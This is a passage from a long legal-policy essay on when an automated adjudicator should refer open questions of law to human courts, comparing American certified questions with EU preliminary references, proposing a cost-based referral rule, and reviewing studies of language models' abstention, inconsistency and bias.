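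| Circuit | Questions certified, 1990–94 | Questions certified, 2015 to early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Eighth | 11 | 2 |
| Ninth | 23 | 84 |
| Eleventh | 49 | 26 |
| District of Columbia | 15 | 1 |

Neither set of figures proves that judges would treat the same case differently. The Ninth Circuit covers nine western states and hears far more appeals than the District of Columbia's court. It also could not certify questions to California in the early 1990s, because the state had no procedure yet. Some of the Ninth Circuit's increase must come from California's later adoption of one.

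The percentages have a different weakness. A rate as high as 92% only makes sense as a share of the cases in which certification came up and was recorded, not of all cases involving unsettled state law. A court whose judges mention certification only when they are about to use it, and otherwise make Erie guesses, will have a very high rate. Another court may certify just as many questions but have a low rate because its judges write a sentence refusing every hopeless request. The gap between 92% and 17% is too wide to ignore, but an unknown part of it reflects what judges write down.

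### States without a procedure

North Carolina is the only state that has never adopted certification. *Case Brief* (2024), a comment on a life insurance dispute, says federal judges there have to predict state law because they cannot ask the state's supreme court, and there is no sign that this has changed since. Breland traces the state's hesitation to earlier rulings of that court, which prevent the legislature from enlarging its jurisdiction. Eisenberg (2008) argued that a constitutional amendment would solve the problem, or that answering a certified question might not count as exercising jurisdiction. A 2017 state bill would have created a procedure with conditions similar to those of the 1995 model.

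Missouri has a certification statute but no working procedure. The statute, *Mo. Rev. Stat. § 477.004*, remains in the 2026 code and requires only that a question "may be relevant" to the case, which is an unusually loose test. But in 1990 Missouri's supreme court held that the state constitution gave it no power to answer such questions, and Eisenberg calls the statute nonfunctional. Surveys that count 49 states with a procedure include Missouri, so the number with a working procedure appears to be 48.

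A federal court in North Carolina can sometimes abstain instead and let the state courts decide the state-law issues in their own proceedings. The Fourth Circuit's *Jefferson Griffin v. North Carolina State Board of Elections* (2025) arose from a contested election for a seat on the state's supreme court. The two sides read the state's election statutes in opposite ways, and neither could cite a state appellate decision that settled the matter. The Fourth Circuit left those questions to the state courts and told the federal trial court to keep the federal issues in case any remained afterwards. This form of abstention requires a federal issue that the state courts' answer might remove. An insurance policy dispute usually has none, so the federal judge has to guess how the state courts would rule.

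## A referral threshold for an automated adjudicator

An automated adjudicator might be able to ask a human court about unsettled questions of law, which a federal judge in North Carolina cannot do. It would then need a referral threshold, a test for which questions to send and which to decide itself. The existing tests for preliminary references and certified questions are not written in a form that a program could calculate, so a designer would have to construct one.

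The test must first identify why the system is uncertain. In the vacuum cleaner dispute, the file may not show whether the buyer agreed to the update, in which case the system should ask the parties. Or the seller's terms may run to forty pages, and the system may interpret them differently each time, although courts settled long ago what such terms mean. A better system or a human clerk could resolve that doubt. If the facts are complete and no authority settles whether removing a feature breaks the rule, the law is open. The system should make a referral only in this last case, because judges in Luxembourg can't know what the buyer clicked, and they shouldn't have to restate settled law because a program is weak.

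Machine-learning models can also be built to decline cases, but for different reasons from these. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two. A model may decline because it can't reliably tell the possible answers apart in cases of that kind ("ambiguity"), or because the case is too unlike its training data ("novelty"). Both reasons depend on the model's relation to its data, not on whether the law is settled. A system trained on bird strikes might therefore decline a case about a deer on a runway, although the Court of Justice's definition already covers it. The same kind of system might decide a claim about a vacuum cleaner that loses its maps because it resembles thousands of ordinary defect claims, although no court has ruled on the point.

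A legal question can be open without being hard, because sometimes the answer seemed so plain that nobody litigated it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) calls a legal question hard if competent experts are likely to disagree about it, and uses dissents in appeal courts as a sign of that. Judges tend to report that few of their cases are hard, according to *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), but the evidence is thin and comes from appeal courts. Nobody knows how often a machine handling small claims would meet a hard question.

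### Claims with a fact missing

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, studied missing facts in claims for unemployment benefits. They worked with Colorado's labor department and wrote 250 questions based on its staff training guides. They deliberately left at least one critical fact out of 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was that the claim could not be decided yet. In one case, a worker was dismissed over drug use at work. Colorado's statute sets five requirements for such cases, and the incomplete version of the file covered only four.

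The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM, giving each the relevant statutes and guidance. All four got between 84% and 90% of the complete cases right. They averaged 15% on the incomplete cases because they usually decided them instead of holding back. Sonnet denied benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of those files contained a disqualifying fact. The models did better when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 held back in 70% of the cases that lacked four facts, but a case that lacks only one looks much like a complete case.

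The researchers then told the models to withhold a decision whenever critical information was missing. GPT 5.2's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on the incomplete cases but fell from 85% to 68% on the complete ones, because it now withheld decisions even when nothing critical was missing. More elaborate prompts could make this worse. One produced 96% accuracy on the incomplete cases but only 53% on the complete ones.

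Structured checklists largely solved the problem. In the researchers' own system, one AI agent extracts a list of requirements from the official guides, another compares each requirement with the facts in the file, and a third reviews the result and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. The system scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the comparison and the review into one step, its score on incomplete cases dropped to 70%.

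Afane and colleagues say they tested for insufficient facts, not for ambiguity in what a rule means. Their checklist would probably not catch such ambiguity. In the vacuum cleaner case, an agent would base its checklist on existing cases about faulty goods and check whether the product matched its description, whether it worked on delivery, and whether the buyer complained in time. The file contains an answer to every item, so the system would decide the claim, even though no court has said whether the seller's duty continues after delivery. A designer could add an item for the authority that settles each point, but the study did not try that.

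*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with ambiguity in the rules. Legislators sometimes leave a statute vague on purpose, so that each side can vote for the meaning it prefers or so that the rule can adapt to new circumstances. Courts have developed doctrines for handling ambiguity, such as disregarding a reading that leads to an absurd result or striking down a criminal law too vague to guide anyone. The paper finds few equivalents in the methods developers use to align AI systems.

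### Tests that come closer to open law

The closest recent test removes the authority instead of a fact. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used passages from American judgments in which a model must pick what an earlier case held from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer. Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding in 30% of the altered passages, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the passages where the right holding was on the list.

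When none of the listed cases quite fit, most of the models in Demir's test chose the closest one, an error a lawyer would recognize. But the right authority did exist and was only missing from the list, whereas an open question of law has no such authority to find.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 federal appeals on which one judge had dissented and asked three models from 2024 which side should win. They put each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with the settings adjusted to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

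It would be tempting to treat such wavering as a sign of open law. But every question in the set had split a panel of judges, and Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly nine in ten of them. The wavering also had more to do with the model than with the law, because the three models mostly wavered on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 unsettled all three. (The researchers left out cases based on state law, which are the ones a federal court could certify.)

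Models can also give inconsistent answers where people would not. Harvard Law School describes a study by Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics, who put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. The answers changed over a period of months and in response to irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Chen concluded that the models can't stand in for the "ordinary reader" whose understanding some judges treat as the meaning of a statute. For a referral threshold, her results mean that an inconsistent answer may come from the model's design and give the court no information about the law.

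Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses his experiment to show how a model can settle on one reading of a contested word and present it as a fact about language. A judge would ordinarily set out the competing definitions and give reasons for choosing among them. If a model gives only one definition, readers can't see that there was a choice to make.

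In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), most models answered "unknown" too often when asked to verify that a precedent had been overruled, even where the evidence was strong, but GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 3 times in 236. None of these tests requires a model to say directly whether existing authority settles a point, and a referral depends on that judgment.

### From Chow's rule to a rule for referrals

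Once the system has found an open question and has some estimate of how likely a human court is to disagree with its answer, it still has to decide whether to refer the question. The standard starting point is Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule that the system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining.

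If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for abstaining, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to know whether it is more than 80% likely to be right, not the exact probability. It should answer whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

The threshold therefore depends on how harmful an error is compared with an unnecessary referral. Demir counted a wrong citation as equal to one, five or ten unnecessary human reviews. When the ratio was one, a cheap decision model working alone did nearly as well as any combination of models. When it was ten, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no study that has measured the true ratio in legal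 research.

Chow's rule treats each case separately. A ruling on a point of law governs every later case that raises the point, so a mistake about the law repeats itself, while one referral can prevent all the repetitions. That suggests multiplying the loss by the number of cases. The system should refer a question when

p × L × n > D + C

Here p is the chance that the human court would disagree with the system's answer, L is the loss from each wrong decision, and n is the number of cases the answer would govern. D is the loss from delay while everyone waits, and C is the cost of the human court's time.

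Some invented figures illustrate the effect of n, the number of cases the answer governs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the court would disagree with the system, each wrong decision costs someone €1,000, and a referral costs €20,000 in delay and court time. For a single case, the expected loss without a referral is 0.3 × €1,000 × 1, or €300, which is far below €20,000, so the system decides. If the answer governs 500 cases, the expected loss is €150,000, and the system refers the question. At a 30% chance of disagreement, the system starts referring at 67 cases. With fewer than 20 cases, it would not refer even if the court were certain to disagree (p = 1), because the expected loss would still be less than €20,000.

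For referral to be justified, p, the chance of disagreement, has to exceed (D + C) ÷ (L × n). That threshold is 4% in the example with 500 cases and 0.2% with 10,000 cases.

The rule fails if the system applies it to one file at a time. Every claim about a lost feature would then have n = 1 and an expected loss of €300, and the system would decide all 500 without referring the question to a court. So n has to be a forecast of all the cases the answer would govern, including those not yet filed. This number also depends on how the question is worded, since a question about removing features by software update governs far more cases than one about this model of vacuum cleaner.

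The cost of delay, D, also grows with the number of cases waiting. If 200 of the 500 claims are already waiting and each costs €50 to hold up, D is €10,000. For an urgent claim, waiting may cost more than the €300 expected loss from deciding at once, and the system would do better to decide that claim and hold the others. If the referral worked like a preliminary reference, though, the system would have to keep at least one claim open, because a European court can refer a question only if it needs the answer to give judgment.

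### How the European and American tests compare

The rule has five ingredients. The European duty to refer gives weight to one of them, while American federal courts can consider all five.

| Ingredient | EU court of last instance | American federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of disagreement | Must refer unless the answer is obvious | Consider how close the question is |
| L, loss per wrong decision | No weight | First Circuit considers the money at stake |
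| n, cases governed | No weight | Seventh Circuit considers whether the issue will recur |
| D, delay | No weight | Second Circuit considers urgency and harm to waiting cases |
| C, court time | No weight | Ninth Circuit considers the state court's workload |

*Costa v ENEL* shows how much the approaches can differ. *From an Unpaid Electricity Bill to the Primacy of EU Law* puts the unpaid bill at about 22 euros in today's money. A system that weighed only that amount could never have justified a referral. Yet the case established that EU law takes precedence over national law, a rule that has governed disputes across the continent ever since. The European duty to refer can be read as assuming that the answer will usually affect many later cases and that a local judge is badly placed to estimate how many.

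Advocate General Bobek's "general issue" condition would have added n to the European test, but not the sum at stake. In *Importance of the Advocate General's Opinion despite non-adoption by the ECJ*, Zöchling thinks that Bobek's rejected proposal could still have some influence as a signal.

American judges make a similar calculation without numbers. In *Lehman Brothers*, as Ripple and Gallagher quote it, the Supreme Court said that certification "in the long run" saves "time, energy, and resources". That saving depends on n, since asking rarely saves anything in the first case. The Ninth Circuit once certified a question in a case about prisoners' petitions for review of their detention. In the order, which FindLaw reproduces, the court acknowledged that its request would add to the California Supreme Court's "substantial caseload" but relied on the question's "importance and its prevalence".

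A very small loss can also justify a referral if enough people suffer it. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts considered certifying the question of whether an old state statute caps notaries' fees at $1.25. One side said the statute applies to notarizations in general, and the other said it applies only to an obsolete procedure for dishonored checks and similar instruments. The court noted that there seemed to be no controlling precedent and that the answer probably mattered to a significant number of notaries. Suppose each customer had paid $10 too much, p was again 30%, and the referral cost $20,000. Under the rule, a referral would be justified once the answer covered about 6,700 notarizations, a small number for a whole state.

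The American list of factors is the better model for a machine, because a machine handling bulk claims can count the files that contain the same clause, perhaps to within a few dozen, while a federal judge can only estimate the number. The weak point is still p, however.

### A system that estimates its own doubt

The same system that may be wrong about the law also supplies p. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. In the example with 500 cases, suppose the true chance of disagreement is 30% but the system puts it at 2%. It calculates an expected loss of €10,000 and decides the issue itself, when the real expected loss is €150,000. An unnecessary referral wastes €20,000, so overconfidence is the more expensive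 mistake, and the gap widens with every case added.

One reply is to check the estimates against results. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let Jev grade answers produced by other AI systems, accepted its verdict when it was confident, and passed the rest to a stronger model. Across 1,610 comparisons, this was slightly more accurate than using the stronger model for everything and cost 41% as much. About 100 labeled examples from each kind of work were enough to set a reliable threshold. But confidence was a poorer guide when a wrong answer was written in a more impressive style, and lawyers' briefs often present wrong answers this way.

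Legal questions also lack the labels. A hundred labeled examples would require a hundred once-open questions that the human court had since answered, and collecting them could take years. Erie guesses that state courts later reviewed would only partly help.

A cruder safeguard looks more promising. The court could set a minimum value for p, say 5%, that applies whenever the system can't cite controlling precedent. The system's own estimate could raise p above that minimum but never lower it. With the same illustrative costs, every open question governing more than 400 cases would then go to a human court. Some of these questions would have obvious answers, but a court can dispose of those quickly, and referral for large groups of cases would no longer depend on the system's estimate of its own reliability.

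### Models that agree with one another

A designer might try to improve the estimate by asking several models. If they all give the same answer, perhaps the answer is obvious in something like the European sense. Chen thinks that when many models agree on a clear case across different prompts and conditions, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, the agreement may reflect a meaning that people share.

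The evidence from hard cases is discouraging. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models matched the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Two models with that accuracy would agree on roughly half the questions if their answers were independent, but the pairs agreed on 70% to 79%. Knowledge of how the court would rule can't explain the extra agreement. The researchers suggest that similar training may explain it, or that their own summaries tilted some questions toward one side.

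Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found a similar pattern with newer models. They asked 26 models and 500 people for figures in 25 situations where the law might require something "reasonable", such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many weeks a buyer has to return a product. The models' answers broadly followed the human ones but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The researchers suggest overlapping training data and similar training methods as likely causes. The models also tended to favor the government and corporations. A panel of such models could agree on an answer that favors the seller of the vacuum cleaner, and the agreement would make that answer look safer than it was.

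Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right. When Demir accepted an answer from the strongest generative model only if a decision model gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, though unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. In the remaining 9.4%, both models chose the same wrong holding, and Demir's passages at least had a correct answer to converge on, which a new legal issue may not. Disagreement among models should therefore raise p a good deal, and agreement should lower it only slightly.

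### Claims that should not have a price

The rule converts every loss into money, but some losses are hard to measure that way. Suppose a tenant faces eviction under a clause that no court has interpreted, the system estimates that the home is worth €60,000 to the family, and the other figures stay the same. If no other tenancy contains the clause, the expected loss is €18,000. The system would decide the eviction without a referral, but it would refer a dispute about a €1,000 charge that affected 500 companies.

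Raising L until the eviction meets the threshold would trigger a referral, but the value of L would be invented. It would be more honest to exclude such claims from the calculation and require a referral whenever the law is open, whatever the sum or the number of cases. The European "slightest doubt" rule for keeping an unlawful national measure in force comes close to this. A legislature could do the same for claims about a person's home, liberty or basic income.

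Basic income belongs on that list because an error over even a small sum can do great harm. Afane and colleagues recall that Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the state found the errors. The system decided without enough evidence, but a wrong reading of the statute would have harmed the same people in the same way.

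Each mandatory referral under these exemptions also takes up judges' time and lengthens the queue for everyone else, so a legislature that exempted every sympathetic claim would soon be rationing that time by delay. Somebody has to choose where the exemptions stop and what figures apply to the remaining claims. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a research tool, not its vendor, should choose how much risk to accept. In a public court, the same reasoning would leave the choice to the legislature or the judges, who can publish the figures and answer for them.

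## Who may ask, and what the question must contain

An automated adjudicator can refer a question only if a court will accept questions from it. Article 267 allows only a "court or tribunal of a Member State" to ask the Court of Justice for a ruling. In the United States, each state decides which courts may certify questions to its highest court. No court seems to have applied these rules to software.

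### What counts as a court in Europe

The treaty does not define a court or tribunal. The Court of Justice works it out case by case, and its usual list appears in *Dorsch Consult* (1997). The Court considers whether:

- a law established the body
- the body is permanent
- its jurisdiction is compulsory
- it hears both sides
- it applies rules of law
- it is independent

Dorsch Consult, an engineering firm that had lost a public contract in Germany, complained to a federal board that supervised such contracts, and the board referred a question. The board did not look much like a court, since it belonged to the Federal Cartel Office, whose officials chaired it, and wrote its own rules of procedure. The European Commission disputed that the board met any of the criteria for a court except permanence.

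The Court accepted the board anyway. The board's decisions were binding, and no other body could do its job. Its members answered only to the law, and the main rules that protect German judges from removal protected them too. Hearing both sides was "not an absolute criterion", though the board did have to hear them. The board also performed a judicial function, since it could find another body's decision unlawful and order a new one.

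EU law alone determines whether a body qualifies as a court, so a member state could not make a program a court by calling it one. None of the six criteria mentions a human being, probably because nobody thought it necessary. Independence comes closest, because the evidence for it in *Dorsch Consult* came from the rules on removing members and keeping them away from cases in which they had a stake. Nobody can threaten a program with dismissal, but its operator can retrain it or change its instructions overnight.

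### Why a private arbitrator cannot refer

In *Nordsee v Reederei Mond* (1982), the Court of Justice refused a question from an arbitrator, Walther Richter, who was also president of the higher regional court in Bremen. Three German shipping groups had agreed to share any European subsidies they received for building thirteen factory ships. When they disagreed, the dispute went to Richter under the arbitration clause in their contract. He had to apply the law, and his award would bind the parties like a final judgment. He asked the Court whether sharing the subsidies was an irregularity under European rules.

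The Court held that these similarities to a court were not enough, because the link between the arbitrator and the state's system of legal remedies was too weak. The companies had been free to choose arbitration or the ordinary courts. The German authorities had no part in that choice and would not automatically intervene in the proceedings.

The British government had argued that references would deprive the parties of the speed, finality and privacy they wanted from arbitration. It added that most arbitrators were not lawyers and would have great difficulty identifying points of European law. The Commission disagreed and would have let any German arbitrator who had to decide by law refer questions.

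Under the ruling, an ordinary court can still refer a question when it assists an arbitrator or reviews an award. But Richter had already pointed out that a German court could set an award aside for a legal mistake only if the mistake was grave enough to offend public policy. A less serious misreading of EU law could therefore bind the parties without any court considering it.

A body can be eligible to refer questions even if it is called an arbitration court. In *Ascendi* (2014), the Court accepted a question from Portugal's tax arbitration court. According to International Tax Review's *Portuguese tax arbitration court qualifies as valid in EU*, that body met all the usual criteria and had a legal basis in the constitution and in a statute on tax arbitration. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *What can we infer from the Ascendi case* (2014) attributes the result to the body's close resemblance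 to an ordinary court.

EU law also limits governments' freedom to move disputes to a body that cannot refer questions to the Court. The treaty in *Achmea*, between two member states, had a clause that let investors take a government to arbitration. The Court held in 2018 that EU law forbids such a clause, largely because the arbitrators might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions about it. A state that moved consumer claims to an AI tribunal outside its court system might well face the same objection.

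### Which American courts may certify

The American rules are simpler because each state can list the courts that may ask. The 1995 Uniform Act lets any federal court, and the appellate courts of other states, certify a question. Many states are stricter, and Ripple and Gallagher's 2020 survey found some that refused questions from federal trial courts. In such a state, the trial judge in the vacuum cleaner class action would have to make an Erie guess and leave certification to the appeals court.

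Parties can ask a federal court to certify a question, but the federal courts control which questions go to the state court, as the Federalist Society's *Certification of State Law Questions by Federal Courts* notes.

A state can also let a body that is not a court certify questions. Delaware amended its constitution in 2007 to let the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates stock markets, certify questions to the state's supreme court. The following year the court answered two questions from the agency about a shareholder proposal. A state could in principle add an automated adjudicator in the same way, but in Europe the treaty's wording is an obstacle.

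### Four systems that might want to ask

| System | Preliminary reference today | Certified question today | Who could adopt the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software drafting for a human judge | Yes, from the judge | Yes, if the state accepts questions from that court | No adoption needed |
| Software deciding small claims inside a public court | Only if a judge of that court makes it | Not from a state's own small claims court | A judge of the same court in Europe; an appeal court in the US |
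| Private AI arbitrator | No | No | A court that assists the arbitration or reviews the award |
| Automated benefits agency | No | No, unless a state lists it | The court or tribunal that hears appeals |

Drafting software raises the fewest problems because the judge still acts as the referring court. The Court of Justice's *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016), an earlier edition of its current guidance, leave the decision whether to refer to the court that must take responsibility for the judgment. A judge may let software write the order but must personally consider the question necessary.

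A benefits agency also fails, but because it decides claims against itself and so is hardly independent of the parties. An appeal tribunal above the agency would resemble the German board in *Dorsch Consult*, which reviewed another body's decisions and could order new ones. But if a claimant accepts a refusal, the case never reaches that tribunal, and the agency would go on applying its own reading of the law to other claimants.

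Small claims are the hardest case. A statute could set up a permanent automated court for them, give it compulsory jurisdiction, make it hear both sides and bind it to the law. The remaining questions would be whether the court was independent and whether the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 allowed it. Recital 61 of the Act, quoted in EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, accepts AI tools that support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

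A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation, but does not itself prohibit anything. The Act's operative text classes certain court software as high-risk, which permits its use under extra duties. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, this category covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Because this wording describes an assistant, software that replaced the judge would fit the category awkwardly, and it would contradict the recital outright.

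If a small claims court followed the recital, a judge would make every final decision and could refer any open question. But a judge who approves finished judgments in batches sees a legal question only after the software has answered it, so the software would have to stop and flag the question before drafting a result.

### The Polish case about assigning judges

A pending reference from Warsaw may clarify how far software can affect a court's independence. It began with two appeals over late commercial payments, according to CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question*. The regional court's governing body removed one judge from cases she already had, and a computer system drew a replacement at random. Poland's justice minister commissioned the system and wrote its rules. Its source code is secret, so neither the parties nor the judges can check the draw. The referring court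 asked whether a court with a judge chosen this way is still an independent tribunal established by law.

CADE calls the system AI-driven, but EU Law Radar doubts that a random number generator is AI. In his opinion of 19 March 2026, Advocate General Dean Spielmann objected to rules that let a court body take cases from a judge without fixed criteria or stated reasons. He would allow a random draw without human involvement if safeguards prevented arbitrary use and undue interference. He did not directly answer whether the source code may stay secret. The Court had not given judgment by late November 2026.

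The case concerns a program that assigns judges to cases, and even that program would need safeguards against the ministry behind it. A program that decided cases would presumably need stronger safeguards, starting with rules on who may change it and who may inspect the changes.

### The English route from arbitration to a court

English law lets a court decide a question of law from a private arbitration without treating the arbitrator as a court. Under section 45 of the *Arbitration Act 1996*, a party can ask the court to decide a question that arises in the proceedings and substantially affects the rights of one or more parties. All the other parties must agree, or the arbitral tribunal must give permission.

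Under the original *Arbitration Act 1996*, an applicant who had only the tribunal's permission had to explain why the court should decide the question. The court also had to be satisfied that an answer would probably save substantial costs and that the party had applied without delay. Parliament removed these extra requirements with effect from 1 August 2025. The court still has discretion, because under the section it "may" decide the question.

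A party takes the question to court, so an AI arbitrator would only have to notice the question and give permission, and not even that if all the parties agreed. Whether English law would recognize software as an arbitral tribunal is unsettled. The arbitration can continue while the court considers the question, and the tribunal may even make its award. The parties can exclude section 45 in their contract. Agreeing that the tribunal need not give reasons also excludes it, so a service that sold quick awards without reasons would prevent its customers from using section 45, perhaps without their noticing.

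A dispute between India and three Mauritian companies shows how widely the section applies and how long an application can take. India wanted an English court to decide which country's law determined who could instruct the companies' lawyers in an arbitration. The tribunal had already ruled on who represented them. Hill Dickinson's *Court affirms that a tribunal is generally entitled to apply the law* (2026) reports that the court could still consider the question, since the tribunal had made only a procedural order and could change its mind. The question must, however, be one of English law. India started the claim on 6 February 2025, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *The Republic of India v CC-Devas Mauritius Ltd* (2026), and the judgment came on 30 January 2026. Even then, the court had yet to determine whether the companies had validly agreed to the application. A process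 this long is feasible for governments and investors, but not for the buyer of a 400-euro vacuum cleaner.

### What the request must contain

An eligible court that decides to refer must write an order that the answering court can use. Article 94 of the Court of Justice's Rules of Procedure requires the order to include the facts, the national law and the reasons for doubt. If the national court has not yet found the facts, it may state the ones it is assuming. Its reasons must show how the EU rule connects to the national law. Düsterhaus (2025) explains in *Preliminary ruling references* that the Court needs enough information to check that it has jurisdiction and to give a useful reply. The Court may refuse a request that leaves out any of the required content.

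The American Uniform Act similarly requires the certifying court to state the question and the relevant facts, showing fully what kind of controversy produced the question. If the parties cannot agree on the facts, the certifying court determines them. It must also acknowledge that the state court may reword the question.

Software could fill in most of this from a file. The statement of reasons would be the most revealing part, since a confidence score of 62% is not a reason. In the vacuum cleaner case, the system would have to show that the existing decisions concern goods that were faulty on delivery, and explain why they do not settle the question of the seller's later conduct. If it could not explain this, the question might not be open.

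The dispute must also be real. Under its recommendations, the Court of Justice does not give opinions on general or hypothetical questions, and the national court must tell it if the case settles. A machine could generate hundreds of imaginary disputes and ask about each before it arose. That would provide certainty earlier, but nobody would have a stake in testing the facts. In *Nordsee*, the Danish government worried that even human arbitrations could become a way to obtain rulings of no use to any actual dispute.

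A seller could exploit this rule by paying off the one buyer whose case was before the Court in Luxembourg. The Court's recommendations suggest joining several pending cases in one request, so that the Court can still answer if some of them end. A system with 500 similar claims could do this easily and should pick buyers who are unlikely to accept the same offer.

American scholars disagree about whether a state court answering a certified question may find facts. *Examining the Power of Federal Courts to Certify Questions of State Law* contrasts two theories. Under the first, the federal case itself moves temporarily to the state court, which may not find facts. Under the second, the state court hears a separate case and may find them. The choice matters for a machine's referrals because, if the human court had to accept the machine's facts, a mistake in the file would produce a correct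 answer to the wrong question, and the system would then apply that answer to every similar claim.

### One dispute, two questions

A question can be accurate and still favor one answer. Suppose the seller of the vacuum cleaner removed its maps because hackers could have used them to see inside people's homes. A system could ask whether a seller breaks the contract by issuing a security update that changes some of a product's functions, or whether a seller may disable, after payment, a function that the contract promised. Both questions describe the same update, but the first invites the answer that there is no breach by making the seller sound careful, while the second invites the opposite answer by making the buyer sound cheated.

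If the Court found no breach in answer to the first question, the system might also reject claims against other sellers, such as a company that removed a feature in a security update and then sold it back by subscription.

Answering courts rewrite loaded or clumsy questions. Szpunar compares two versions of one question from *Alchaster* (2024). The United Kingdom wanted Ireland to surrender a man for trial on terrorism charges, but after the alleged offences it had made its rules on early release from prison less favourable to him. In its question, the Irish Supreme Court listed eight considerations, most of which suggested that surrender was safe. For example, British courts had upheld the new rules, and he could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The Irish court then asked whether it was "entitled to conclude" that he had shown no real risk to his rights, or had to inquire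 further.

The Court of Justice shortened the question to whether a court that has relied on Britain's general guarantees to rule out a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights must also assess the risk under the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Irish wording had presented those guarantees as reasons not to examine the risk further. The Court instead considered whether they were enough, and answered that the Irish judges had to examine the risk for themselves.

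A long list of questions can also hide the issue. The Bulgarian reference in *DZI*, about an expert who used software to prepare a report for a court, contains ten questions. Several are near-repetitions, and EU Law Radar reduces the ten to three. A language model asked to be thorough could easily produce forty. Governments deciding whether to comment would receive them all, because even when a long request is sent to them only as a translated summary, the Court of Justice's Rules of Procedure require the summary to contain the full text of the questions.

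### Who should check the machine's wording

The parties should see the draft question before it goes to the court, because they know the dispute best and each has a reason to notice what the other's version leaves out. But this check works only if both take part, and most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond. In bulk claims, the sides are also unequal, because the seller's lawyers would read every draft while each buyer would see only one, probably without a lawyer.

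The answering court can correct a question's wording, but not an omission it doesn't know about. In *Alchaster*, the judges could shift the emphasis because the Irish court had explained its reasoning in full. If an order about the vacuum cleaner never mentioned the security flaw, the Court of Justice would have no reason to suspect one. It can ask the referring court for clarification, but this works only if it notices the gap and whoever referred the question can reply.

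That leaves a human officer of the referring court, preferably a judge, who can compare the draft with the file. In Europe, a judge would have to adopt the machine's question anyway. The risk is that the officer signs the draft without thinking about it. The Court of Justice faced a related problem in *SCHUFA* (2023), where a credit agency calculated a score and a bank formally decided whether to lend. As EU Law Radar explains, the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An officer who approved every draft unchanged would be in much the same position as the bank.

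To make the officer's review a real check, the system could write the question twice, once as each party would put it, and give the officer both versions with the file. The officer would then write the final question. This would take longer than approving a single draft, but a referral that governs hundreds of claims justifies the extra time. Having both versions would also help counter the bias toward corporations that Patel and colleagues found in language models. A model with that bias might describe the removal of the maps as a security update every time, and an officer who saw only that version would have no reason to object.

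## Decisions not to refer, and how they are checked

The parties, the answering court and a human officer can all improve a badly worded question, but only if someone decides to refer it. When a judge settles an open question of law without referring it, there is no referral order for anyone to read. In the vacuum cleaner case, the judge might write only that the vacuum cleaner matched its description on delivery and that the claim therefore fails. A later reader couldn't tell whether the judge had considered and rejected a referral or had never noticed the question.

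### The duty to explain

In *Consorzio* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a court of last instance that does not refer a question of EU law must give reasons showing that one of the CILFIT exceptions applies. It based this duty on Article 267 and on Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing. Nilsson's *Why National Courts Must Explain Non-Referral* reports that Sweden had already enacted a similar duty in 2006, after the European Commission began proceedings against it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, had also been asking for reasons since 2011.

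*Consorzio* did not deal with supreme courts that select their own cases. Slovenia's Supreme Court hears an appeal only if it raises an important legal question, and it used to reject other applications by stating that they did not meet this condition. In 2022 Slovenia's Constitutional Court annulled one of these rejections because the judges had not explained why they were not making a reference. The Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required an explanation. *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral* (Fajdiga, 2026) describes this request as an apparent attempt to get around the Constitutional Court.

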